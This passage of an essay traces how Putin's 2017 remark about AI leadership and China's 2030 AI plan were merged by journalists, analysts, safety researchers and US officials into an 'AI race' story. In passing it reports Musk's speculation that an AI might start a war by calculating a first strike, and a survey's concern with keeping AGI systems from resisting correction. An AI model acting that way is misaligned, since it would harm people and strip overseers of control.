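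This weakness may explain the part of the remark that the headlines left out, because the country furthest behind has the most to lose from someone else's monopoly and would gain the most if sharing were the custom.

Gregory Allen, who co-wrote a Harvard report on AI and national security, was not reassured by Russia's weakness in AI. He told Axios that Russia had never led in internet technology either, yet had built a force of hackers able to knock out part of Ukraine's power grid. By his argument, a country can be dangerous with AI without coming close to leading in it, whereas Putin had stressed leadership when he spoke to the children.

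### The strategy of 2019

Putin returned to the subject on 30 May 2019, while discussing a national AI strategy at a Moscow school. The state news agency TASS reported in *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* that he said if someone could have a monopoly in AI, "they will rule the world". This was a much stricter condition than the leadership he had spoken of in 2017, since a leader can still have close rivals. He still said only "someone", but Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) explained the sentence as a belief about "any government" with a big enough lead. This time that reading had better support, because Putin had also described the struggle for leadership in AI as global competition and called for Russia's "technological sovereignty".

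The money under discussion was modest. TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* reports a deputy prime minister's estimate of about 90 billion rubles, or $1.3 billion, over six years. That is a little over $200 million a year, about a fifth of what the American government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015.

Putin signed the strategy, the Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), on 10 October 2019. It is far more restrained than his remark. Its goal was to secure Russia's "entry into the group of world leaders", which implies that Russia was not yet in the group and that the group would have other members. TASS reported that a month later, at a conference in Moscow, Putin also spoke of becoming "one of the global leaders".

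Some of the goals were still ambitious. By 2024, Russia was to develop microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any in the world. Basic research was to work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the strategy describes as AI that can solve various problems, think and adapt like a person. One suggested route was to imitate the way bee swarms or ant colonies make collective decisions. Unlike China's plan, the strategy gives few numbers. It defines success in research as a "significant increase" in papers, citations and patents, and leaves the specific targets to a later action plan.

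The strategy also helps to explain what Putin meant by monopoly. Its drafters complained that "the few leading participants" in the world AI market were building barriers to keep others out. Participants in a market are mostly companies, so the Kremlin's fear of a monopoly concerned foreign firms as well as foreign governments. The priority uses they listed were civilian, from predicting equipment failures to choosing drug doses. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Autonomy in Russia*, a report by CNA, a research centre sponsored by the US Navy, similarly found that Russia's AI goals make most sense as part of its economic modernisation, although its leaders also considered military innovation essential. Russia had no reason to publish its armed forces' plans in a civilian strategy, so the document provides little evidence of what they were.

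### What Putin said later

Putin later named the competitors that his remark had left out. In November 2022 he called competition among states "simply fierce", according to TASS, and admitted that Russia had some catching up to do. A year later he warned against a Western monopoly in AI and promised a more ambitious strategy (GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*). By December 2024 he wanted Russia to be a world leader in adopting AI (TASS's *Russia should become world leader in adopting AI*), a goal a country can pursue with technology invented elsewhere. In November 2025 he told another Moscow conference that "critical dependence on foreign AI systems is unacceptable".

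That dependence was already heavy. Sokolov, a Ukrainian military analyst, cites an estimate by a Russian state-linked centre that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. In December 2025 a Russian manufacturer presented the country's "most powerful AI platform", which runs on American processors that are illegal to export to Russia. Russian industry hoped that by 2030 it would master a generation of chipmaking that dates from 2011, far from the strategy's goal for 2024.

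In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) blames the war in Ukraine, sanctions and the emigration of specialists for Russia falling further behind in AI. But he thinks the deeper cause is political, because entrepreneurs without secure property rights or independent courts have little reason to build large companies in Russia. The founder of Yandex, Russia's main internet company, set up the AI computing firm Nebius, which is based in the Netherlands and has a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft.

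Putin's forecast about drones has held up better than his claim about leadership. Sokolov describes Russian drones that use an American Nvidia module to navigate without satellite signals, and cites a Russian industry source as saying that all new models at the front could lock on to targets automatically. Russia built these weapons with imported parts while ranking 31st of 83 countries in a 2024 index of AI capacity, much as Allen had expected.

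In August 2026 Putin spoke to students about AI again, this time in Novosibirsk. According to NeMoskva's *Gray matter is shrinking* (2026), he said AI might divide people into an intellectual elite and those who "just press buttons".

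## How reporters, analysts and AI safety researchers joined the two statements

Some reporters were already describing a race in the six weeks between China's plan and Putin's remark in the summer of 2017. On 3 August, The Verge published *China and the US are battling* (2017), which the think tank CNAS also posted on its site. The article gave the plan's goal as becoming "the world's leader in AI by 2030", which leaves out the innovation centre and ignores the ambiguity of the Chinese phrase. Anthony Mullen, a research director at the analyst firm Gartner, told The Verge that AI was "a two-horse race between China and the US", which excluded Russia.

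So reporters could treat the plan as one side's entry in a race without any help from Putin. But the plan didn't say what the winner would gain. The State Council had set dates and output targets for an industry, and a trillion yuan of gross output was not an obvious cause for alarm in Washington. Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but he named no competitor and no date. Writers who combined the two statements had a complete story, in which China was the challenger, it had set a deadline, and the winner would rule the world.

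### Musk's reply to Putin

On 4 September, three days after Putin's lesson, Elon Musk shared another article from The Verge with the comment "It begins". In its headline, Putin said that "the nation that leads in AI" would rule the world, which replaced his "whoever" with a country. The Irish News (2017) printed Musk's next posts, in which he listed the competitors as "China, Russia, soon all countries w strong computer science" and said he thought competition for AI superiority "at national level" was the most likely cause of a third world war. Musk named the two countries together, although he didn't mention China's plan and none of the news reports has Putin mentioning China.

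Gajanan (2017) reported the posts for Fortune the same morning, in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*, and paraphrased Putin's "whoever" as "whichever country". Anyone who read only that article would have thought Putin and Musk agreed on who was competing.

At least one reader disagreed with Musk. Andrew Kemendo, who ran a technology company in California, told him that governments "suck at AI" and that the winner would be a corporation that built its own military. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reports Musk's reply that governments would take AI from companies "at gunpoint, if necessary". This is a serious argument for treating states as the real competitors, because if a government can seize whatever a company builds, it may not matter much who built it. But it doesn't show that governments were racing to build AI in 2017. It concerns who would hold the technology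 in an emergency, and the conflict it describes is between a government and the companies on its own territory.

Musk also wrote that "one of the AI's", rather than a country's leaders, might start a war if it calculated that striking first was the likeliest path to victory. That was closer to what he had been saying all summer. In July he had warned American governors about AI, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible". The War Zone's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* places Putin's remark in the context of that dispute between two company heads over whether the technology itself was dangerous.

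### One Harvard report and several articles

Gregory Allen responded to both men the next day in a CNN opinion article, *Putin and Musk are right* (2017). Putin had said that leading in AI would bring power, and Musk that competing for the lead would bring war, but Allen took both statements as signs of the same contest. He wrote that no head of state had expressed Putin's view so frankly before, but that "national security leaders in the United States, China and around the world" increasingly shared it. Allen thus treated a remark from a school lesson as evidence of what other governments believed. He added that the pursuit of AI superiority brought new risks.

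In July, before Putin spoke, Harvard's Belfer Center had published a report that Allen co-wrote for the American intelligence community. It compared AI's likely effect on warfare with that of aircraft and nuclear weapons. Putin's remark gave reporters a reason to write about the report, which led them to an expert who took the remark seriously. Axios turned to Allen when it covered Putin's words on 10 September.

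WIRED's article on a "new global arms race" also dates from early September. A citation that dates it to August must be wrong, because the article opens with Putin's words from 1 September. The error is small, but it misleadingly suggests that the press announced an arms race before Putin made his remark.

In *Robots going to war is no longer science fiction*, a Reuters commentary published on 20 September, Apps (2017) used Putin's remark to support Musk's warnings about autonomous weapons. He wrote that Putin had made it clear Russia would "plow resources" into AI, although no such promise appears in the news reports of the lesson. He then wrote that "China too is pushing ahead", but he was referring to drone swarms and didn't mention the plan. He also cited the Harvard report and its warning of an "inevitable" arms race.

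The War Zone, which covers military technology, said that Putin had not been speaking specifically about military uses, but most of its article is about weapons. That description is fair for his remark on AI leadership but not for his forecast about drones, which the article also quotes.

*China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (September 2017) reported that China meant to exceed all other nations in AI by 2030, but that its checklist was "strikingly similar" to the policies in the Obama administration's reports. Both governments wanted long-term research money, cooperation between companies and the state, more trained specialists, and work on the technology's risks. This similarity could have changed how Americans saw the plan, since a plan largely copied from American policy would be weak evidence of a secret strategy for domination. The headline instead presented the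 similarity as China using American policy against the United States.

By 6 October, the plan and the remark had appeared together in one paragraph of 13D Research's *China, Russia and the U.S. are running neck-and-neck* (2017). 13D Research begins the paragraph with the Harvard report, then says that America has no roadmap like that of China, "which plans to dominate AI by 2030", and that Russia will make 30 percent of its military equipment robotic by 2025. The paragraph ends with Putin's sentence about ruling the world, attributed with the words "Putin warns".

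Each part of that paragraph differs from its source. "Dominate" is much stronger than anything in the Chinese text. The paragraph presents a Russian target as something that will happen, and turns Putin's observation into a warning, leaving out his objection to monopoly and his offer to share. It also describes Russia as having "effective technological-military parity" with the United States, although Russia lagged far behind in AI.

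Allen's report appears in all four of these pieces, by CNN, Axios, Reuters and 13D, within about a month. Someone who read them all might have counted four independent judgements that an AI arms race had begun, but much of what they read was based on that one report. Even if the report was good, repeated coverage of it added no further evidence.

Musk's post, like Putin's sentence, was quoted only in part. It opened with a list of countries that he said would soon include many more, and it ended with "imo", for "in my opinion". Allen's article quoted only the part about superiority and war. A podcast announcement, CNAS's *National Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), quoted the same part beside Putin's sentence and asked whether the world was at risk of an AI arms race. The National Interest (2017) also quoted the two together in an October opinion article, after stating that nations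 were "already jostling for advantage". Putin's sentence is a prediction about whoever comes to lead in AI, so it isn't evidence that nations were already competing.

In 2022, the Foreign Policy Research Institute observed that analysts still often quoted Putin's words and then attributed Russia's work on AI weapons to the need to compete in a "so-called global AI race". But Robert Work had already described the Russian general staff's interest in robotic units in 2015. The weapons programme therefore predated Putin's remark, which was at best a comment on it.

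### Targets become forecasts

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave the plan its most influential American summary. At a CNAS conference on 1 November 2017, he said that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. The dates came from the plan, and Schmidt attributed these claims to the Chinese government. But for 2025 the State Council wanted only some technologies and applications to lead the world, a much narrower goal than being better overall. It was also setting goals for its own officials, and it admitted that China was badly placed to reach several of them.

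Lis Siegel, an Oxford researcher who studies the origins of the race, told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Schmidt had earlier doubted China's prospects and that the plan seems to have changed his mind. Schmidt already sat on a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation, and he later chaired a national commission on AI. Siegel thinks people like Schmidt matter because they move between companies and government, so when they adopt an idea that others are already discussing, it starts "moving". The trade dispute between the United States and China and their generally more hostile relationship had already made people receptive to the story, and Siegel doesn't claim that one or two people created it.

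Siegel also blames a lack of knowledge in Washington, where few people had independent expertise in AI, few knew China at first hand, and fewer still had both. That explains some of the misreading, but good information was easy to find. The analysis by Creemers and colleagues had been available since 1 August, and a reporter could have read it in an hour. Doubts about the Chinese bureaucracy were harder to fit into a headline than a date by which China would dominate AI.

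By the end of November, news outlets were reporting which countries were winning in AI. In *U.S. Is Losing to Russia and China in War for Artificial Intelligence*, O'Connor (2017) covered a new report for Newsweek by Work, who had left the Pentagon, and the data company Govini. Despite the headline, the story said only that America "risks falling behind". A day later, The Next Web's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) described a CNAS study by Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators for DigiChina. According to the site, Kania's analysis had the United States leading for another five years. If so, the United States was still ahead, though perhaps losing ground, and readers would hardly have guessed that from the two headlines.

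### The space race and Sputnik

Commentators used the Cold War comparisons to suggest what America should do next. In *The Next Space Race Is Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Policy on 3 November 2017, the retired general John R. Allen (not Gregory Allen of the Harvard report) and the entrepreneur Amir Husain wrote that Putin had "echoed" a forecast by Lyndon Johnson. As Senate majority leader, Johnson had told his colleagues that the winner of the space race would gain "control, total control, over the Earth".

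Johnson's sentence sounds like Putin's, but his forecast was wrong. The United States reached the Moon first and didn't gain total control over the Earth. The benefit Allen and Husain mention is a generation of inspired scientists, technologists and optimists, which other countries can have at the same time. Their example is therefore a reason to fund science, but it is hard to use it that way without admitting that it also gives a reason to doubt Putin's claim.

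Reporters who used the Sputnik analogy changed which country was in shock. The New York Times, as quoted by Robohub, had written cautiously of "a sort of Sputnik moment for China". In August, The Verge wrote that the world "might" have had its second Sputnik moment, but stated outright that China, not the United States, was getting the wake-up call this time.

By 30 November the roles had reversed. *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen, 2017), a CNN report, included Work's warning that the United States was facing another "Sputnik moment". In this comparison, China and Russia took the place of the Soviet Union. Siegel also describes the American reception of the plan as a Sputnik moment for Washington.

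Both versions could be true, since two rivals can alarm each other. But the American version's comparison to Sputnik is flawed, because China's plan was an intention rather than an achievement. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union could put an object into orbit, and AlphaGo's victories showed what a machine could do, while the plan set out what Chinese officials hoped to have in 13 years.

The Sputnik analogy also implies a recommendation to spend more, because that is how the United States responded to Sputnik. A CFR article explicitly called for a "surge of focus and funding" like the one that launched the space race, and said China would probably dominate AI without a massive change in American policy. Transformer reports that a sponsored article in The Atlantic, by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining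 moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, published in 2018, gave the Chinese version of the comparison without the qualifier "sort of", saying that AlphaGo's victories "turned into China's 'Sputnik Moment'". Lee's evidence supports a narrower claim. He was describing the view from his investment fund in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and wrote that the matches challenged and inspired "people here", which makes him a good witness to the mood of Chinese founders and investors.

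Hass and Balin, writing for the Brookings Institution, described "near-daily" references to the Cold War in discussions of China during Donald Trump's first term, and frequent comparisons with an arms race. With such language so common, writers no longer needed to cite Putin's remark, or even the plan, to introduce AI as a contest between countries.

Some writers quoted Putin's remark on AI leadership but argued against a simple reading of it. In May 2018 the political scientist Michael Horowitz opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* with the remark. He quoted it more fairly than most, keeping the sentence about opportunities and threats. He then compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many other things possible, rather than to a particular weapon. If companies drive the technology, it may spread quickly from one army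 to another, and whoever gets it first may keep the advantage only briefly. If military AI proves hard to adapt from commercial products, the early leaders could stay ahead. Putin's remark is roughly right in the second case and wrong in the first, and Horowitz thought it too soon to tell which would happen.

### The quotation in a survey of AI safety

AI safety researchers were pairing the two statements within a year. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, May 2018) is meant to guide newcomers through research on AGI, AI that at least matches people across a wide variety of tasks. Most of it covers technical problems, such as how to give a system the right goals and how to keep it from resisting correction. About three pages near the end discuss public policy, and they mention Putin and the State Council in consecutive sentences.

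The survey reports that universities, companies and other organisations were working together well, but that there was a "negative dynamic" between nations. It quotes Putin's remark that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will become the leader in the world" as the typical example of growing "arms race" rhetoric. The next sentence, which begins with "Relatedly", says China's announcement included the aim of "being the global leader in AI technology by 2030".

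The English reports quoted Putin as saying "ruler". The survey credits its quotation to Apps's commentary, but the wording there, and in the Gulf Times copy, is "The one who becomes leader in this will become ruler of the world". The first half of the survey's version follows RT's translation, with "whoever" and "sphere", and the second half matches neither. Someone probably combined two versions from memory or notes. The change makes Putin sound milder, but nothing suggests that it was deliberate.

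Changing "ruler" to "leader" also makes the two statements easier to join. Putin had spoken of power over the world, and the State Council of a position in a field of technology. A writer who puts these different claims next to each other ought to explain the connection. With "leader", both seem to be about leadership in the world, and the word "Relatedly" needs no explanation.

The sentence on China also contains an error. It dates the announcement to 8 July 2017, when the State Council completed the plan, instead of 20 July, when the plan was released. The survey takes the strong reading of the plan's goal, with a single global leader. But it also quotes the plan's aim of "creating a safer, more comfortable and convenient society", which few newspapers did, so readers learn that the plan was about more than competition.

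Everitt and colleagues called the talk of a race "rhetoric", cited Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had criticised it, and hoped that research organisations would moderate it. Yet in the next sentence they called what had happened a "policy shift" and connected it with Chinese and American competition for talent. Elsewhere in the survey they wrote that South Korea and Japan had quickly begun large investment programmes, spurred by AlphaGo's victory and by China's activities. Within a paragraph or two, they had made examples of how politicians talked part of an account of what governments were doing, although a quotation from Putin is evidence only of the talk.

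Neither Putin's remark nor the State Council's 2030 goal was about AGI, the subject of the survey. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist, since governments seldom separated it from general AI policy, so they used general AI policy instead. Siegel says, however, that one term in the Chinese plan caused consternation around 2017 because it seemed to mean that China was pursuing AGI in the Western sense. Carson Elmgren later looked into the translation, and Siegel says the term more probably referred to general-purpose models. It appeared in a passage on basic research, which would be an odd place for the central aim of a national programme.

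### States in place of teams

The same survey also covers the older concern about teams and firms, a few paragraphs before Putin's remark. It repeats a finding from the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that sharing information between teams can make a race to AGI more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. It also passes on the researcher Seth Baum's advice to stop presenting AGI as a winner-takes-all race, since a fast race that neglects safety is likely to produce an unsafe system, whoever finishes first. The survey also reports the worry that "several competing organizations" would find it hard to resist building more capable and less controllable AI.

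These arguments and the model apply equally to two laboratories in one city and to two superpowers, but the remedy differs. A government can impose a safety rule on all the companies under it at once, so no company need fear that complying will let a rival win. States have no authority above them, so they need an agreement that each can check. A government that believes it is racing other states may also refuse to regulate its companies at all. The choice between "teams" and "states" therefore had practical consequences, and the two quotations gave safety researchers little basis for making it.

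Most AI safety researchers hadn't connected the two statements. Everitt and colleagues compared several research agendas, including those of DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found that only the Future of Life Institute's was broad enough to cover the legal, economic, political and military consequences of AGI. Technical researchers kept studying how a system might go wrong, regardless of who built it.

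The change came in AI governance, a newer branch of the field that studies the institutions and politics around the technology. Everitt and colleagues refer their readers to the political scientist Allan Dafoe's 2017 course, *Global Politics of AI*. In August 2018 Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ding also worked. Much of the agenda concerns relations between states. Dafoe asks what could set off an international AI race, how dangerous it would be, and which agreements or institutions might prevent or end it. He also asks when a state would close AI research to outsiders or take control of it, a possibility Musk had raised in his "gunpoint" remark.

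Dafoe treats the race as a possibility to investigate, and most of his questions about it concern how to avoid it. He lists firms, researchers and the public as actors alongside governments. One of his questions is how much it would matter to the world if a particular country, such as the United States or China, led in AI, or if the leader were merely based there.

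## How governments wrote the race into policy

American officials wrote rivalry with China and Russia into their main strategy documents within months of Putin's remark, but those documents cite neither his words nor China's plan. The citations appear instead in hearings and in briefing papers for members of Congress.

### Two strategies built on rivalry

The White House (2017) published its National Security Strategy on 18 December 2017. The strategy calls China and Russia "revisionist powers", countries that want to change the international order in their own favour. AI is a small part of the text. It comes last in a list of eight technologies that matter for growth and security, after gene editing, nanotechnology and others, although the strategy adds that the field is progressing rapidly. A later passage on propaganda warns that rivals will use AI to exploit personal data and says that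 China already uses it to rate its citizens' loyalty.

The proposals that mattered most for AI companies concerned technology in general. The White House accused competitors "such as China" of stealing intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It promised to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and to consider restricting science students from some countries. It justified these proposals by citing theft and takeovers, not China's 2030 goal.

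The Department of Defense published its *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) a month later. "Inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism, is now the primary concern," the Pentagon wrote. It cited China's military build-up in the South China Sea and pressure on its neighbours, and Russia's violations of other countries' borders. AI falls under "advanced autonomous systems", the seventh of eight areas in which the Pentagon promised to invest. The Pentagon also repeated Robert Work's point from 2015 that rivals will be able to get commercial technology too, which would make the military lead the strategy sought harder to keep.

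### What Congress read and heard

The Congressional Research Service is a non-partisan office that prepares background briefings for members of Congress and works only for them. Its report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, dated 26 April 2018, cites both China's plan "to capture the lead in AI by 2030" and Putin's remark in its second sentence. Less than two months after China released the plan, Putin "publicly announced Russia's intent to pursue AI technologies".

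No news report of Putin's lesson records such an announcement. The CRS also quoted him as saying that the leader in "this field will rule the world", which matches neither RT's translation nor AP's. These are small errors, but many congressional staff would have started with this briefing and read on its first page that two governments had declared their intentions.

The CRS then set out choices for Congress, beginning with funding. The Pentagon had spent just over $600 million on unclassified AI work in the 2016 budget year, while American technology companies had invested an estimated $20 to $30 billion. Some officers and scientists wanted more military spending on AI. Critics replied that companies already developed products to 90 percent of what the military needed, so paying for the same research again would waste public funds.

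Congress could also press for a single Pentagon office to oversee AI, or tighten the rules on foreign investment. The CRS reported that Chinese investors had put $1.3 billion of venture capital into American AI companies between 2010 and 2017. It also reported that the US Air Force expressed an interest in software from Neurala, a Boston start-up, in March 2017, but that a Chinese state-run firm invested in the company before the Air Force made an offer.

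The rest of the briefing is more balanced than its opening. The CRS reported that China's funding system was often corrupt and that half of Chinese data scientists had less than five years' experience. Russia's defence budget had fallen by 7 percent in 2017, with more cuts to come. Some experts accepted that China was a rival but argued against racing. They thought that China's wish to be first might leave it with unsafe military systems, and that it would be unethical for the American military to sacrifice safety standards because of outside pressure to move faster.

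Later editions of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* kept China's plan and Putin's remark together. The January 2019 edition changed only the verb for China's aim, from "capture" the lead to "take" it. The November 2019 edition still opens with the plan and the remark, but the next sentence begins with "Similarly" and adds the American defence strategy. This made the United States a third example of the trend, and a Chinese analyst could have cited the paragraph as evidence that the Americans were racing.

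Politicians used the plan more freely in hearings. The House Armed Services Committee's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019) records a subcommittee hearing on 9 January 2018. Elise Stefanik, the Republican chair, gave "achieving dominance in artificial intelligence [AI] by 2030" as an example of China's "top-down government-driven agenda". Jeffrey Ding would soon call this picture of Chinese policy a myth. Stefanik also drew a lesson about Congress, which was then funding the government through temporary bills. She wanted the under secretary for research and engineering, a newly re-established Pentagon post, to have the power and money to lead a national effort.

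Paul Scharre of CNAS, one of the witnesses, gave the goal as "the global leader in AI by 2030". He used China's ambitions to criticise American policy. According to news reports, Chinese firms saw the Trump administration's "anti-immigrant policies" as a chance to attract talent from the United States, and the Pentagon had created barriers that kept Silicon Valley companies away. *Tighten Monitoring Of Chinese Investments, Experts Tell HASC* (Clark, 2018) reported that the witnesses also wanted closer attention to which companies China was buying into. In a single afternoon, speakers who had brought up China's plans asked for steadier budgets, a stronger research office, friendlier immigration rules and more scrutiny of investors. Most could have argued for these measures without China, but its 2030 goal gave each of them a deadline.

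Jim Langevin, the senior Democrat, wanted American superiority but warned against a strategy that "simply attempts to counter one country's activities", and asked for continued collaboration with scientists abroad. Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, traced China's technology drive to a programme that Deng Xiaoping had approved three decades earlier, and said that every Chinese leader since had supported the effort. By his account, the 2017 plan continued a long-standing policy.

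The House's own report on AI, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), used neither China's plan nor Putin's remark. It summarized hearings by a subcommittee on information technology, where Will Hurd, a Republican, was chairman and Robin Kelly was the senior Democrat. Hurd and Kelly's main recommendation was a steady increase in federal research spending. They cited the 200 percent growth in China's research and development spending between 2000 and 2015, and American science officials' expectation that it would pass America's by the end of 2018. Those figures cover research of every kind, from medicine to aircraft, so they are weak evidence about AI. The two witnesses they quoted on flat or lagging government funding worked for the chipmakers Nvidia and Intel.

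Hurd and Kelly found it "particularly concerning" that an authoritarian country such as Russia or China might overtake the United States, but they gave more pages to jobs, privacy, bias and the malicious use of AI. They also wanted officials to check whether existing rules covered a risk before writing new ones.

Press coverage of the report brought China's plan back into the discussion. Axios' *Sounding an AI alarm in Congress over China* (2018) reported that "as the White House idled, China implemented a national plan", and that the two countries were now in a race. The next day, 26 September, the same subcommittee held the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Countering China* (2018). It had called its three AI hearings earlier that year "Game Changers".

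### The order and the Pentagon's AI strategy

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI on 11 February 2019. *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published in the Federal Register, opens with the claim that the United States "is the world leader" in AI research and use. It names no rival country, referring only to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The Pentagon had called China a "strategic competitor" a year earlier, so government officials would have understood that the phrase included China.

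Trump ordered agencies to treat AI as a research priority but gave them no new money, which only Congress can provide. He gave his advisers 120 days to write a plan, which they could keep secret, for protecting America's advantage. He also told officials to open government data to researchers, give preference to American citizens in fellowships and look for ways to reduce barriers to the use of AI. The order mentions neither China's plan nor Putin's remark, perhaps because Trump was announcing that America led and had little reason to quote foreigners who hoped to replace it.

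The Pentagon published a summary of its own AI strategy a day later. It wrote that "other nations, particularly China and Russia" were investing heavily in military AI, which threatened to erode America's advantages and destabilise the international order. It therefore argued for adopting AI quickly across the armed forces through a new office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The proposed uses were often modest, such as predicting when parts of a fighter jet would fail.

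Some of the summary's most alarming language was adapted from the defence strategy of January 2018. The summary warned that failure to adopt AI would mean "eroding cohesion among allies and partners", reduced access to markets and a decline in American living standards. The strategy had used almost the same words about failing to meet defence objectives in general. The Pentagon therefore needed no Chinese or Russian statement about AI to make this argument about rivalry.

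Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) contrasted Trump's text with the Pentagon's, noting that Trump's left out China. It then said the Pentagon treated Chinese intelligent weapons as "an existential threat to the international order". That is stronger than the Pentagon's own words, "erode" and "destabilize", and it leaves out Russia. Readers also needed to know that the Pentagon had promised talks between armed forces, openness about research into AI ethics and safety, and work on global guidelines for military AI, partly to reduce misperception and miscalculation.

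| Text | Cites | What the authors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| White House, security strategy, December 2017 | Neither | Protection of technology; tighter review of foreign purchases |
| House Armed Services Committee, hearing, January 2018 | The plan | Steadier research money; a stronger Pentagon research office; scrutiny of investors |
| Department of Defense, defence strategy, January 2018 | Neither | Military adoption of AI, among many other things |
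| Congressional Research Service, April 2018 and later editions | Both | No recommendation; choices on money, a Pentagon office and foreign investment |
| Hurd and Kelly, September 2018 | Neither | More federal research money |
| Federal Register, executive order, February 2019 | Neither | Priority for AI research; a plan to protect America's lead |
| Department of Defense, AI strategy, February 2019 | Neither | Military adoption through a new office |

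### What they would have written anyway

Most of these proposals are older than China's plan and Putin's remark. In April 2017, three months before China released its plan, the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out hostile activity in drone footage. In 2016, a board of outside advisers under Eric Schmidt had recommended that the Pentagon create a centre for AI, and Greg Brockman and the Obama White House had asked for research money. Hurd and Kelly told the Trump administration to build on Obama's reports.

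Officials had also begun to treat AI as a security matter. *A 21st Century Science, Technology and Innovation Strategy for America's National Security* (Fetter and Fall, 2016) listed "artificial intelligence and autonomy" among the areas where new technologies could create unpredictable threats, along with cybersecurity, synthetic biology and climate change.

The United States was also scrutinizing Chinese investment before Putin's remark. In September 2017, less than two weeks after the remark, Trump stopped a Chinese-backed firm from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an American chipmaker. The buyer had announced the deal in November 2016, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) had been examining it for months.

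This reflected a broader change in American foreign policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2017 National Security Strategy* describes how the Trump administration made great-power rivalry a central concern again, after decades in which the focus had been on rogue regimes and terrorists. Hass and Balin call that rivalry the "organizing principle" of Trump's foreign policy. The administration already saw China as its chief competitor in trade, at sea and in space, so it would have seen China as a competitor in AI regardless of what the State Council published.

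A rough test of the two statements' influence is to imagine the arguments without them. Without its second sentence, the 2018 CRS briefing would still offer Congress the same choices, because the evidence on investment, weapons and budgets comes from other sources. Losing the AI plan would have weakened Stefanik's and Scharre's arguments more, because it was a prominent example of their claim that China makes long-term plans and carries them out, though Scharre could also point to Chinese programmes in biotechnology and quantum computing.

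This test can miss influence, because public strategies seldom have footnotes and the Pentagon's were summaries of classified documents. An official may have had China's plan in mind without citing it. The plan may also have hardened the general view of China that shaped these texts. Still, it seems safe to conclude that the two statements didn't create the policies of 2017 to 2019, though they may have affected how soon some of those policies came and who found it easy to argue for them.

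### From a commission to the chip controls

Stefanik's legislation is stronger evidence of influence. In March 2018, two months after her hearing, she introduced a bill to create a commission on AI and national security. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that August, in its annual defence act. Schmidt became its chair and Robert Work its vice-chair. Both had already described AI as a contest with China.

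In its final report of March 2021, the Commission wrote that it took seriously China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. That ambition is the stronger reading of the plan's 2030 goal. The commissioners used the contest to justify every kind of measure in the table above, on a much larger scale. They wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 and the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025.

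The Commission also wanted limits on trade, mainly in chips. AI research spreads through published papers and people who change jobs, and a government can do little to stop either. But advanced chips are physical goods, and only a few companies can make the machines that print their circuits. The most advanced of these machines come from the Netherlands, and Japan makes some of the others. The Commission proposed that the American, Dutch and Japanese governments jointly block sales of the best machines to China, and that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

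American policy then went beyond this advice. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the Commission's work.

Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department announced the new export controls. They covered three things:

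- the most powerful AI chips, which companies could no longer sell to China without a licence that officials would normally refuse;
- equipment for making advanced chips in China;
- help from American citizens and residents to Chinese factories that make such chips.

The Commission had suggested a narrower measure for AI chips, meant to prevent their use in human-rights abuses such as mass surveillance. The department's rule also applied to civilian buyers, because officials thought they couldn't reliably tell a civilian data centre from one that also served the army.

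In the announcement, Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, referred to the plan's goal, saying that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030" and was using its computing power for surveillance and military modernisation. Oddly, she used the mildest version of the goal, "a world leader", to justify the toughest measure yet, while politicians asking only for research money had spoken of dominance.

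This doesn't show that the plan caused the chip controls. The Trump administration had restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019 and had pressed the Dutch government to stop exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines, in disputes that began over telephone networks, spying and trade. But of the measures that followed 2017, the chip controls have the clearest documented connection to the plan, through the Commission that Stefanik proposed and in the words of the official who announced them. They also restricted China's access to high-end chips, which the State Council had listed among the country's weaknesses.

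### A race for "global dominance"

By July 2025, American officials no longer needed to cite a foreign text to introduce the AI race. *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's new AI strategy, opens with the claim that America is racing for "global dominance" in the technology. In 2018, Stefanik had attributed that goal to a Chinese plan that doesn't use the word "dominance."

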